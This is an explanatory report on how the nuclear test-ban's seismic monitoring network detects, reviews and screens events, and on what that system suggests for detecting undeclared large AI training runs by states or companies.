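# Nuclear test-ban seismic monitoring as a model for detecting undeclared large AI training runs

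## What the nuclear test ban monitors, and why it is compared with AI training

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, by any country and for any purpose. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect violations. Computers at its data centre turn the sensor readings into lists of events, which human analysts then check. Since 2023, several researchers have asked what governments could learn from this kind of monitoring about artificial intelligence. An equivalent system for AI would look for large training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) that a state or company had kept secret after promising to report them. Nobody has built such a system, and governments have made no agreement for it to monitor. The nuclear system, by contrast,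 has handled real data for more than two decades.

### The treaty and its status in 2026

Negotiators tried for a complete ban long before 1996. In 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban seemed to need inspectors on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, Mark Daley (2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two sides signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

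The 1996 treaty has no such exception and sets no minimum size. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty. In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he said that the five states recognised as nuclear powers by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, however small. Subcritical experiments, which stay below that point, remain permitted.

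Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force. All 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified the treaty but later withdrew its ratification. Elsewhere, support is nearly complete. The CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) reports 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of July 2026.

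The sensor network already operates under a preparatory commission that the signatories pay for, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) describes funding problems that threaten the monitoring. According to Kimball, no state is openly violating the ban, but the United States has accused China and Russia of very small tests, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing, which stopped in 1992.

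### The sensors and the data centre

The treaty's network is the International Monitoring System (IMS). The CTBTO had certified 307 of its 337 planned facilities by July 2026. The facilities use four technologies, and a protocol to the treaty sets how many of each kind there should be.

| Kind of station | What it picks up | Planned number |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves travelling through the ground | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) |
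| Hydroacoustic | Sound travelling through the oceans | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80, plus 16 laboratories |

Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. Seismic waves cross a continent in minutes, and the country that set off the explosion cannot stop them at its border. They can show where and when an event happened, but a large chemical explosion produces them too. Radioactive debris is the evidence that an explosion was nuclear, but it may take up to two weeks to drift to a station, and an underground test may release very little of it.

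All the readings go to the International Data Centre (IDC), also in Vienna. The CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre* (2008) put the flow at about five gigabytes a day. The centre's computers produce lists of events within hours, and analysts review them over the following days. Member states can request the finished bulletins or all the raw data, so a government with its own seismologists can repeat the analysis.

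### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training determines. The computer feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from what the developer wanted, adjusts all the numbers slightly, and repeats this a great many times. A training run is one such computation from start to finish, whether it produces a new model or substantially changes an old one. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

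Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, such as multiplications. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. To compare data centres that use different chips, they convert the hardware into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. A chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

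Some arithmetic shows why a large run is hard to do discreetly. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, a round number for illustration. An H100 can do nearly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and in a big run perhaps 40 per cent of that is useful work, or 4 × 10^14. Then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

which is about 7,900 years on one chip. With 30,000 chips it takes a little over three months, and with 100,000 about four weeks. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, counting the servers around it and the cooling, the smaller cluster draws some 42 megawatts the whole time, about as much as 35,000 American homes. The larger cluster finishes sooner but draws 140. A developer can exchange time for chips and power, but cannot escape the product of the two except by finding a more efficient method or a better chip.

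A training cluster also needs very fast links between its chips, because they split each step of the computation and must exchange results before starting the next. The 2026 *Summary* of the verification problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists this need for bandwidth among the features that make large-scale training stand out. MIRI argues for an international halt to advanced AI development, so it has a stake in verification being possible. Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event" for similar reasons, since it takes chips, power and coordination.

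Even if a data centre is visible from outside, it may be hard to tell whether it is being used for training. Most chips that run models can also train them, and a data centre that serves a popular chatbot may hold as many chips and draw as much power as one that is training the chatbot's successor. Inference does follow a different pattern, since it consists of many separate requests that the operator can spread over many machines, but observers outside the building may not be able to detect the difference.

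AI monitoring might be easier than test-ban monitoring in one respect, because the violation takes longer. A nuclear explosion is over in a fraction of a second, so the CTBTO can act only afterward. A training run lasts for weeks or months, so an alarm could come in time to stop it. Once the developer has trained the model and copied it, as Daley notes, detection gives "information, not a warning".

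### False alarms, missed detections and base rates

A test for violations can raise a false alarm by flagging an innocent case, or it can miss a real violation. Making the test more sensitive reduces missed detections but adds false alarms. How likely an alarm is to be a real violation also depends on the base rate, which is how common violations are among the cases examined.

In an example with invented numbers, monitors test 10,000 data centres once a month, and ten of them are hiding an undeclared training run, a base rate of one in a thousand. The test catches 90 per cent of real cases, so it flags nine of the ten. It also flags 1 per cent of the 9,990 innocent sites, which adds about 100 false alarms. The analysts receive about 109 alarms, and about one in twelve is genuine. If only one data centre were cheating, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, even though the test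 would be just as accurate.

A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing its unit, which may be a site, a training run or a window (the stretch of recorded data that the test examines at one time). For example, if the monitors ran the same test every day, with the same 1 per cent rate each time, they would get about 100 false alarms a day and 3,000 a month. Published figures on detecting AI training do not all use the same unit.

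This base-rate problem is severe for the test ban, because earthquakes and mine blasts are common and nuclear tests have become extremely rare. For AI, nobody knows the base rate, because there is no rule yet and so there are no violations to count.

### Hidden facilities and hidden use

"Detecting undeclared training" can mean finding an undeclared data centre or finding undeclared training inside a known one. To find an undeclared data centre, monitors have to search a whole country for buildings, power lines, cooling equipment or missing chips. In a known data centre, they have to establish what the chips are doing. MIRI divides the work in the same way, into tracking where AI chips are and checking that the tracked chips are not doing large-scale training. Its suggestions for checking include keeping activity logs that auditors can read later, repeating a sample of the logged work on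 trusted machines, and classifying work from its power draw and network traffic. These methods do not help monitors find an undeclared data centre.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not make any. The agency's original system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapon programmes behind those undeclared facilities were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close, and governments greatly strengthened the rules in response.

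The test ban's seismic network is closer to a search for hidden facilities than to a check for hidden use of known ones. It needs no list of sites, since it can detect a large enough explosion wherever it happens. Hidden use is a problem at the old test sites, where the treaty permits subcritical experiments but bans very small nuclear explosions. Kimball, in the Arms Control Association speech, warns that such explosions might go undetected. As a remedy, he cites a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's experiments using radiation detectors at the test sites. So even under the test ban, telling forbidden from permitted activity at a known site seems to require on-site instruments and the host's consent. That makes a seismic network a poor precedent for detecting hidden use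 of known AI facilities.

A developer might also split one run across many data centres, each too small to attract attention. MIRI warns that monitoring only large sites would encourage developers to do this. Monitors might know where every data centre is and still miss the run unless they could connect the parts done at different sites.

### Who has made the comparison

Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, wrote the first close study of nuclear verification as a guide to AI agreements. He compared three families of treaties, including test bans, and found that the strongest widely used verification system in each had no known major failure. This is modest evidence, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious cheating for those systems to catch. He concluded that, with substantial preparation, the main difficulties in verifying AI agreements would be no worse than ones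 governments had already managed. That conclusion concerned inspections and mechanisms built into the chips, and Baker did not argue that sensors outside a data centre could monitor AI training as seismometers monitor the test ban.

That idea is more prominent in recent work from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. They take the IMS as one model for a future AI monitoring network. The comparison is imperfect, they write, because a cluster of AI chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, and because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the inspection procedures for chemical weapons have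 changed little since 1997.

In an essay, Daley considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. Daley thinks arms control offers ways to think about evidence and intrusion, but no assurance that the rivals would want a deal. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive has less reason to disclose what it is training.

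### The diplomatic situation

As of early December 2026, no agreement between states limits AI training. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have only begun to talk. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, they decided to open an official dialogue during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, two years after the previous official talks. In late September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel through which either government could alert the other to a serious incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear what kind of incident would count.

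As of mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. A week earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that officials had held technical-level conversations and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The American plans for the dialogue, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described them, included shared testing methods, checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but not the declaration of training runs.

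Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

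## From station signals to an event list reviewed by analysts

The IDC's programs draft a list of all the seismic events they detect each day, and analysts correct every event on it and add real ones that the programs missed. An AI monitoring system that copied this design would have analysts review every case its programs detect, not just a few suspicious ones.

North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, was fairly small, with a body-wave magnitude (mb, measured from waves that pass through the Earth's interior) of 4.1. The instruments that recorded it included one in San Ignacio, Bolivia, about 17,000 kilometres away.

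### Detecting a signal at one station

*Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* (Graham and Le Bras) gives the time of the explosion as 01:35:28. The wave passed through the Earth's core and reached Bolivia about 20 minutes later. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a chapter of a manual for seismologists, shows the recording before and after filtering. Wind, ocean waves and traffic keep the ground moving slightly all the time, and the test stands out much better once filtering has removed everything except vibrations between one and two cycles per second.

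The detection program handles seismic data in ten-minute blocks. It first looks for faults such as gaps, spikes and frozen readings, and repairs what it can. If more than about a third of a channel's data is unusable, the program usually leaves that channel out for the whole block. It then filters the rest into several overlapping frequency bands and computes a ratio in each:

ratio = average signal over about 1 second ÷ average signal over about 60 seconds

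If the ratio passes a set threshold, the program records a detection. At a typical station with one set of sensors, the threshold is 3.5 in the band that shows the North Korean test clearly, and 6 in the band between four and eight cycles per second. The longer average rises with the background noise, so a wave must be larger to be detected when there is a storm near the station. This reduces false detections from noise, but a wave that would be detected on a calm day may be missed on a windy one. The later automatic steps work only with detections, so they cannot recover a missed wave.

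Thirty of the 50 primary seismic stations are arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over an area. A wave reaches the sensors one after another, so the program shifts each recording by the delay expected for a wave from a particular direction and then adds the recordings together. This strengthens a wave from that direction, while the noise, which differs from sensor to sensor, partly cancels. Coyne and colleagues give an example from GERES, an array in Germany, where three combinations of direction and frequency band gave signal-to-noise ratios of 4.4, 7.5 and 3.0 for the same wave, and the program kept the combination with 7.5.

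Next the program refines the arrival time and measures the wave's size, direction and speed across the ground. The speed helps identify the type of wave. Waves from a distant event come up steeply, so they reach all the sensors of an array at nearly the same moment and seem to cross it very fast. At 11 kilometres per second or more, the program labels the signal a P wave (a compression wave, the fastest kind) from over 2,000 kilometres away. Between 5.7 and 11 kilometres per second, it labels the signal a P wave from a nearer event, and between 2.9 and 5.7, an S wave, which shakes the ground sideways and travels more slowly. It treats anything slower as noise. The exact limits depend on the station. For stations without an array, the IDC uses rules based on the direction of the shaking, or small neural networks that separate signals from noise, distant waves from near ones and P waves from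 S waves.

### Combining the stations

A second stage of processing sorts the detections from all the stations into events. This is hard because there are typically more than 100 earthquakes a day, according to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, and their waves overlap as they spread. The program that has done this work since the IDC's early years, Global Association, divides the Earth's surface into a grid. For each cell, it works out when waves from an event there would have reached each station, then looks for detections that match. Many cells yield a candidate event, often from overlapping sets of detections, and the program has to choose among them. For the 2006 test, its final event was based on 13 detected waves.

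To locate an event, the program starts with a guess at the latitude, longitude, depth and time. Standard tables give the travel time of each kind of wave from that point to each station. The program then moves the guess so as to make this sum as small as possible:

sum, over all observations, of [(observed − predicted) ÷ σ]²

Here σ is the expected error of an observation, which combines the error in measuring the wave with the error in the travel-time tables. Observations with smaller expected errors count more. Directions and speeds enter the sum in the same way as arrival times. The program repeats the adjustment until the location moves by less than half a kilometre and the time by less than half a second.

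A good fit does not prove that the event is real. When only a few observations constrain the four unknowns, the program can often find a place and time that fit unrelated signals.

### The automatic lists and their timing

The IDC runs this second stage three times, as more data comes in. Each run produces a Standard Event List (SEL), which member states can see immediately.

| List | Delay | What goes into it |
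|---|---|---|
| SEL1 | 1 hour | Data from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| SEL2 | 4 hours | Also infrasound, and data requested from auxiliary seismic stations |
| SEL3 | 6 hours | Also any data that arrived late |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) | Target of 10 days; 2 days once the treaty is in force | The analysts' corrections and additions |

These delays come from *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Older descriptions differ. In 2008 the CTBTO gave two, six and twelve hours for the automatic lists and four to six days for the REB, and Coyne and colleagues gave three hours for SEL2. The IDC has revised its deadlines since 2010 to allow for late data and signal travel times (Mialle, Brown and Arora, 2019, *Advances in Operational Processing at the International Data Centre*). Infrasound is the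 slowest signal, taking almost an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres at about 0.3 kilometres per second.

Auxiliary stations send data only on request, and the IDC's computers make these requests based on the events already on SEL1. An event missing from SEL1 therefore doesn't prompt a request, even though it may be a weak event for which more data would help.

### What the analysts do

No person takes part in any of this until SEL3 is ready. Analysts then review every event on it. They find false events, which they delete, and "split" events, where the program has listed one earthquake as two. In "mixed" events the program has combined signals from two separate earthquakes. Qorbani and colleagues, who work in the unit that does the review, describe five steps:

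1. In the first pass, an analyst opens each SEL3 event, corrects the arrival times and the names of the waves, adds signals that belong to it and recalculates the location.
2. In the scanner step, programs propose events that may be missing from SEL3. One of them shows when waves from a possible event should have reached each station, so that the analyst can look for signals at those times.
3. In manual scanning, the analyst looks through the recordings themselves, and particularly at clear signals that do not yet belong to any event.
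4. In the review, an analyst checks the location, signals and measurements of each saved event.
5. A final quality check looks for inconsistencies across the whole bulletin.

As the CTBTO described it in 2008, senior analysts and scientists also review the work of the first-line analysts.

Analysts correct the automatic results extensively. Graham and Le Bras found that, in finished REB events from 2000 to 2020, analysts had changed the arrival time of 47 per cent of the signals and the name of 32 per cent. Analysts had also added 23 per cent, which were missing from the automatic events. Coyne and colleagues put the error at 0.7 to 1.7 seconds for automatic arrival times and 0.1 to 1.1 seconds for analysts' times. P waves travel several kilometres a second, so these differences affect the calculated location of the event.

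In *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019) compared location errors in SEL3 and the analysts' bulletin. They used 292 events from 2013 that the International Seismological Centre, which collects earthquake data worldwide, had located to within five kilometres. The average error was 81 kilometres in SEL3 and 21 kilometres in the analysts' bulletin.

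### Which events count

Every event the analysts save goes into the Late Event Bulletin (LEB). The REB includes only the LEB events that meet stricter rules, which the IDC calls event definition criteria, so it omits some real events.

To enter the LEB, an event normally needs signals from three seismic stations, two infrasound stations or two hydroacoustic stations, or some combination of these. Graham and Le Bras list one exception, for an event "identified to be of particular interest", so analysts have some freedom to keep events that don't meet the usual requirement.

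An event can enter the REB only if at least three primary stations recorded it and its weight is at least 4.6. Hydroacoustic and infrasound stations count as primary for this purpose. The weight is the sum of the points given to each measurement used to locate the event. Coyne and colleagues list these points as follows.

| Wave and station | Arrival time | Direction | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
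| First P wave, seismic array | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Later wave, seismic array | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| First P wave, single seismic station | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Later wave, single seismic station | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hydroacoustic wave | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Infrasound wave | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |

If three single stations each record a first P wave, the event scores 4.2, which is too low to qualify. If one of the three is an array, the event scores exactly the required 4.6. Two arrays that each record two waves give a score of 6.6, but the event fails because it has only two stations. Data from auxiliary seismic stations add no points, although the IDC uses them to improve the location. The automatic lists have a lower threshold of 3.55, which two arrays can reach with one P wave each.

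The stricter rule limits how many small events the bulletin has to cover. Earthquakes become much more numerous as their size falls, and for the REB Graham and Le Bras describe the relation as

log₁₀ N = A − 1.33 × mb

where N is the number of events of a given magnitude and A is a constant. Going down by one unit of magnitude multiplies the number of events by 10^1.33, or about 21. Going down by just 0.3 multiplies it by 2.5. The bulletin is complete down to about magnitude 3.9, so if the same relation holds below that point, even a modest gain in sensitivity would more than double the analysts' work.

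### False events and missing events

Qorbani and colleagues counted about 1,270,000 events on SEL3 between June 1999 and May 2023. Over the same period the LEB had about 945,000 events and the REB 760,000. The difference between SEL3 and the LEB, about a quarter of the automatic events, understates how many of them analysts rejected, because the LEB also includes events that analysts added.

Graham and Le Bras found that about 20 per cent of LEB events were additions. If that share holds for the longer period, analysts added some 189,000 of the 945,000 events, and the other 756,000 came from SEL3. Analysts would then have rejected about 514,000 automatic events, or 40 per cent, which is close to the 43 per cent that Graham and Le Bras report directly. For the REB, they report that 17 per cent of events were additions and that half of SEL3 events did not enter the bulletin. The totals for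 the longer period give the same result.

The 43 per cent figure is the best published estimate of the share of SEL3 events that are false, but it is probably a little too high. When an analyst merges the two halves of a split event, one entry disappears even though its signals were real. An event recorded by only two stations fails the three-station rule but may be real. SEL3 averaged about 145 events a day over the whole period, so at this rate analysts rejected about 60 a day.

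*Application of detection probabilities in the IDC global phase association process* (2011) uses an example to show how an analyst, or a better program, can recognise a false event. In it, researchers at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that operates several of the stations, examined a SEL3 event in north-west Africa to which the program had assigned signals from four stations. Three of the four had a close to zero chance of detecting an event of that size at that place. A station in Niger had a 98 per cent chance of detecting it but recorded nothing, and 22 stations in all were better placed to detect it than the third-best of the four. The signals had almost certainly come from somewhere else. The researchers called this typical of many false events, but stressed that most SEL3 events are real.

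Ali and Alamneh's *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* examines the events that the automatic lists miss. Analysts add 17 to 21 per cent of the events in the bulletins by scanning. Most of these additions are below magnitude 4 and are based on fewer than eight measured waves, and they often come from regions with high background noise. They are mostly tiny earthquakes that are irrelevant to the treaty. But the 2006 North Korean test was only slightly larger than magnitude 4, so a country that wanted to hide a test would aim for the range where the programs are weakest.

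The additions also cannot reveal events that the analysts missed. Finding those requires an independent list, such as the 292 well-located events of 2013. SEL3 contained 99 of them and the LEB 126. Nearly half, 144, were missing from both lists and from a test list made with a newer program. Many of the 144 were probably too small for a worldwide network to detect and known only from nearby instruments, so the result does not mean that the IDC misses half of the events that matter. The measured rate of missed events depends heavily on which list is used for comparison.

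### NET-VISA

The newer program is NET-VISA, short for Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis. It grew out of a CTBTO conference in 2009, and Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth published the method in 2013. NET-VISA starts from the same detections as Global Association but also takes account of the stations that recorded nothing. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, a preprint, calls ignoring those stations a key weakness of standard systems.

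The method is Bayesian, which means that it combines how plausible an explanation was beforehand with how well it accounts for the data:

P(explanation | detections) ∝ P(detections | explanation) × P(explanation)

An explanation proposes a complete set of events and classifies each detection as a signal from one of those events, trailing vibration after an earlier wave, or noise. The program learns most of the probabilities from bulletins that analysts have corrected. These probabilities include how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, and how often it records false signals.

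NORSAR's African example shows why stations that record no signal matter. The station in Niger recorded nothing, which had only a 2 per cent chance of happening if the event was real. This divides the odds in favour of the event by about 50. Global Association builds events from the signals it has and does not adjust the odds for missing ones.

Because NET-VISA cannot try every possible explanation, it begins with events that individual detections suggest. It then repeatedly reassigns signals, shifts locations and deletes events that do not make the data more probable, keeping changes that improve the overall result.

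NET-VISA's prior probabilities include a map of where earthquakes usually happen, so people at the IDC asked whether the program might overlook a test in a region with few earthquakes. To prevent this, the map gives every place on Earth some probability. In a trial on data from 2013, NET-VISA found that year's North Korean test with a score of 821.5, which the location had lowered by only 12.7. That is reassuring for a test that many stations recorded, but a very small test with signals from three or four stations would score much lower, and its location would matter more.

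*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) puts the reduction in missed events at 60 per cent compared with Global Association. Results from the IDC's operations are similar. Between July 2018 and July 2019 the IDC ran both programs on the same detections. About 70 per cent of REB events were on Global Association's list and 86 per cent on NET-VISA's, so the missing share fell from 30 per cent to 14, a reduction of 55 per cent. (The 30 per cent is higher than the share of events that analysts add, probably because this comparison matched events by their signals and rough location. An automatic event that an analyst had changed beyond recognition would count as missing.)

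NET-VISA made much less difference to false events. On Global Association's list, 56 per cent of events had no counterpart in the REB, compared with 53 per cent on NET-VISA's. Because NET-VISA's list was about a sixth longer, it contained more such events in total. Some of these were real events too small for the REB. In one early trial, two analysts reviewed NET-VISA's suggestions for three days of data that the IDC had already finished analysing. Of the 116 candidates, 42 were real events that nobody had found before, but only six of those were large enough for the REB.

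The evidence on location is mixed. The 2017 paper reports significantly better accuracy for NET-VISA. In the comparison by Le Bras and colleagues, however, NET-VISA's average error on the 93 well-located events that appeared on every list was 90 kilometres, compared with 75 for SEL3 and 19 for the analysts. NET-VISA did find more of the 292 events than the analysts had, 135 against 126.

The IDC introduced NET-VISA slowly. In July 2017 it began running the program alongside Global Association, without using the results in the REB. Since January 2018 all the analysts have used its suggestions in the scanner step. By 2019 the IDC planned to replace Global Association completely. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing the full version in 2023 (*Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*).

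In its annual report for 2025, the CTBTO (2026) announced that Working Group B, the body in which member states' experts oversee the verification system, had approved a switch to NET-VISA's list as the analysts' starting point. The approval came 16 years after the first conference presentation. Analysts will review the new list as they did the old one.

### The analysts' workload

Better stations and programs have so far increased the analysts' work. According to the totals in Graham and Le Bras, the analysts saved about 107 events a day in the LEB from 2000 to 2020. Ali and Alamneh's totals, which run to the end of 2024, imply about 138 a day for the last four years, an increase of 29 per cent. The number in the REB rose more slowly, from about 87 a day to 102. Much of the extra work therefore goes into real events recorded too weakly for the main bulletin.

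Qorbani and colleagues write that the number of analysts has risen only slightly over the same decades. They estimate that at least 20 per cent of the work exceeds their unit's capacity, and that the unit often needs two outside helpers to deliver the bulletins on time. An understaffed unit has a reason to stress the problem, but the event counts support the trend. The analysts single out infrasound as especially time-consuming, although it contributed to only 53,500 of the 945,000 LEB events.

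The workload also surges after large earthquakes, which set off aftershocks for weeks. The busiest periods on record followed the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. Aftershocks could also hide a nearby explosion, since their signals would overlap with those of the explosion. In 2019, Le Bras and colleagues planned to test NET-VISA on artificial data with an explosion in the middle of an aftershock sequence.

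With a ten-day target, the analysts can spread the work from such a burst over quieter days. Once the treaty is in force, they will have two days, which leaves far less room for a backlog. The automatic screening for earthquakes will not help them meet that deadline, because it runs only on events they have already reviewed.

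## Screening out earthquakes after the review

The IDC's computers start screening events automatically as soon as the analysts release the REB, and nobody has to approve the results. Harris and Lober (2014) write in *IDC System Specification Document* that screening aims to remove events that fit a natural cause or a man-made one other than a nuclear explosion. In an official statement, the CTBTO (2009) mentions only events "clearly consistent with natural phenomena". That is closer to what happens in practice, because the IDC's screening tests can recognise many earthquakes but can't tell a mine blast from a nuclear explosion.

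*Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by IDC staff members Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, describes the procedure and its results over more than two decades. The program first copies all REB events into a second bulletin, the SEB, and gives each one scores and a category. It then makes a third bulletin, the Standard Screened Event Bulletin (SSEB), which leaves out the events that look natural. Those events stay in the other two bulletins, so a government that distrusts the screen can still look at every event.

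Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, calls the tests "experimental provisional" criteria.

### What the tests look for

Each test assumes that the event may have been an explosion and looks for strong evidence that it was not. *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms* (Anderson, Patton and colleagues, 2011) explains that wrongly removing a nuclear explosion could have grave political or even military consequences. The IDC therefore accepts only a very small chance of that error, which leaves many harmless events in the bulletin.

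Depth is the simplest evidence. Underground tests are shallow because someone has to dig the hole. *Exploitation of the IMS and Other Data for a Comprehensive Advanced Analysis* (Murphy, Kohl and colleagues, 2010) gives 100 to 800 metres as the plausible depth range for the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009. Many earthquakes start tens or hundreds of kilometres down. If an event is deeper than anyone could place a bomb, even after allowing for errors in the calculation, it was not a nuclear test. This works less well for shallow earthquakes, because distant stations usually give only a rough depth.

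Another test compares mb, which is measured from P waves that vibrate about once a second, with the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, which is measured from waves that travel along the Earth's surface and vibrate about once every 20 seconds. If a shallow earthquake and an explosion have the same mb, the earthquake usually has the larger Ms. The usual explanation is that a fault slips over a wide area and takes some time, while an explosion is a very brief push from almost a single point. Coyne and colleagues called this the IDC's most effective screening test. Deep earthquakes also make weak surface waves and so resemble explosions on this test, but the depth test can remove them.

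For events at sea, the program uses the hydroacoustic stations. Sound travels very far in the ocean, so an explosion in the water would produce clear signals there. The program checks whether the whole area where the event may have happened lies offshore. If it does, and the stations that should have picked up an explosion recorded nothing like one, the event was almost certainly an earthquake under the seabed.

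The program also calculates a fourth score, which the IDC does not use, by comparing the sizes of P and S waves at stations in the same region as the event. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and makes mostly P waves, whereas a slipping fault makes strong S waves. The comparison works very well in Korea. Murphy and colleagues calibrated it on about 400 earthquakes and presumed mine blasts around the peninsula, using vibrations between seven and nine cycles per second, and both the 2006 and 2009 tests stood out clearly from the earthquakes. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) compares all six North Korean tests with six aftershocks of the last two. Above four cycles per second, the chance of confusing the two groups was negligible. The study did not include ordinary earthquakes from the area, and the researchers warn against extending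 the result to them.

Working Group B, the member states' expert body, decided against using the P/S score because it would increase the risk of screening out an explosion. The IDC still calculates and stores the score. The Korean work suggests why the experts were cautious. High-frequency waves fade quickly, and Murphy and colleagues could use only four of the 11 regional stations they tried for the 2009 test. How fast each kind of wave fades also varies by region, so a ratio typical of earthquakes in one place could come from an explosion in another. A worldwide screen would need a separate calibration for each region, and most have never had a nuclear test to calibrate it on.

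### The decision rule

The program puts each event into one of four categories. In effect, it asks these questions in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Is mb below 3.5? Then the event is "not considered".
2. Was it impossible to calculate any score? Then the category is "insufficient data".
3. Is any score above zero? Then the event is "screened out".
4. Otherwise, the event is "not screened out".

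An earthquake of magnitude 3.4 stays in the screened bulletin even if it happened 300 kilometres down, because the program checks magnitude before depth.

A single positive score is enough to remove an event, even if the other scores look like those of an explosion. This makes sense if the score is right, since no explosion happens at a depth of 300 kilometres, whatever its surface waves look like. But it also gives the screen several chances to make the same mistake. If each of three independent tests would wrongly remove 2.5 per cent of explosions, the chance that at least one of them removes a given explosion is

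1 − 0.975³ = 0.073, or about 7 per cent.

Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, suggested two remedies to Working Group B. One is to make each test stricter, so that the combined risk stays at the chosen level. The other is to combine the evidence before deciding. For each test, the program would calculate p, the probability that an explosion would look at least as much like an earthquake as this event does. It would then add the results:

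X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + …)

A large X means the tests together are strong evidence against an explosion. Anderson and Selby tried combining tests this way with a simulated depth test, and planned to repeat it with the IDC's operational data. More than a decade later, the rule that Villagrán and colleagues describe still treats each score separately.

Under this rule, missing data are never a reason to screen out an event, so an event stays in the bulletin if the stations recorded too little for any of the tests. An AI monitoring system that followed the same rule would keep a data centre on its list whenever the readings were too poor to interpret. This would lower the risk of missing an undeclared training run, but it would make the list long.

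### An average day

The REB has contained about 100 events a day in recent years. With the shares that Villagrán and colleagues give as typical, based on 2012 to 2024, the program sorts them like this:

| Category | Events per day | In the screened bulletin? |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 32 | No |
| Not considered (mb below 3.5) | 35 | Yes |
| Insufficient data | 19 | Yes |
| Not screened out | 14 | Yes |

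About 68 of the 100 events remain after screening. The program did not test 54 of these, because they were too small or too poorly recorded. It tested 46 events and removed 32 of them, or about 70 per cent. The other 14 remain because no test gave strong enough evidence that they were earthquakes. Like the untested events, these 14 are not suspected explosions, and nearly all of them were presumably earthquakes or mine blasts.

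The screen works much better on large events. The following table uses the approximate shares that Villagrán and colleagues give for different magnitudes. The 17 and the 60 are the remainders after subtracting the other two categories, and the last row does not add up exactly because the published figures are rounded.

| mb | Screened out | Insufficient data | Not screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
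| 3.5 to 4 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| 4 to 4.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Above 6 | 95% | 2% | 5% |

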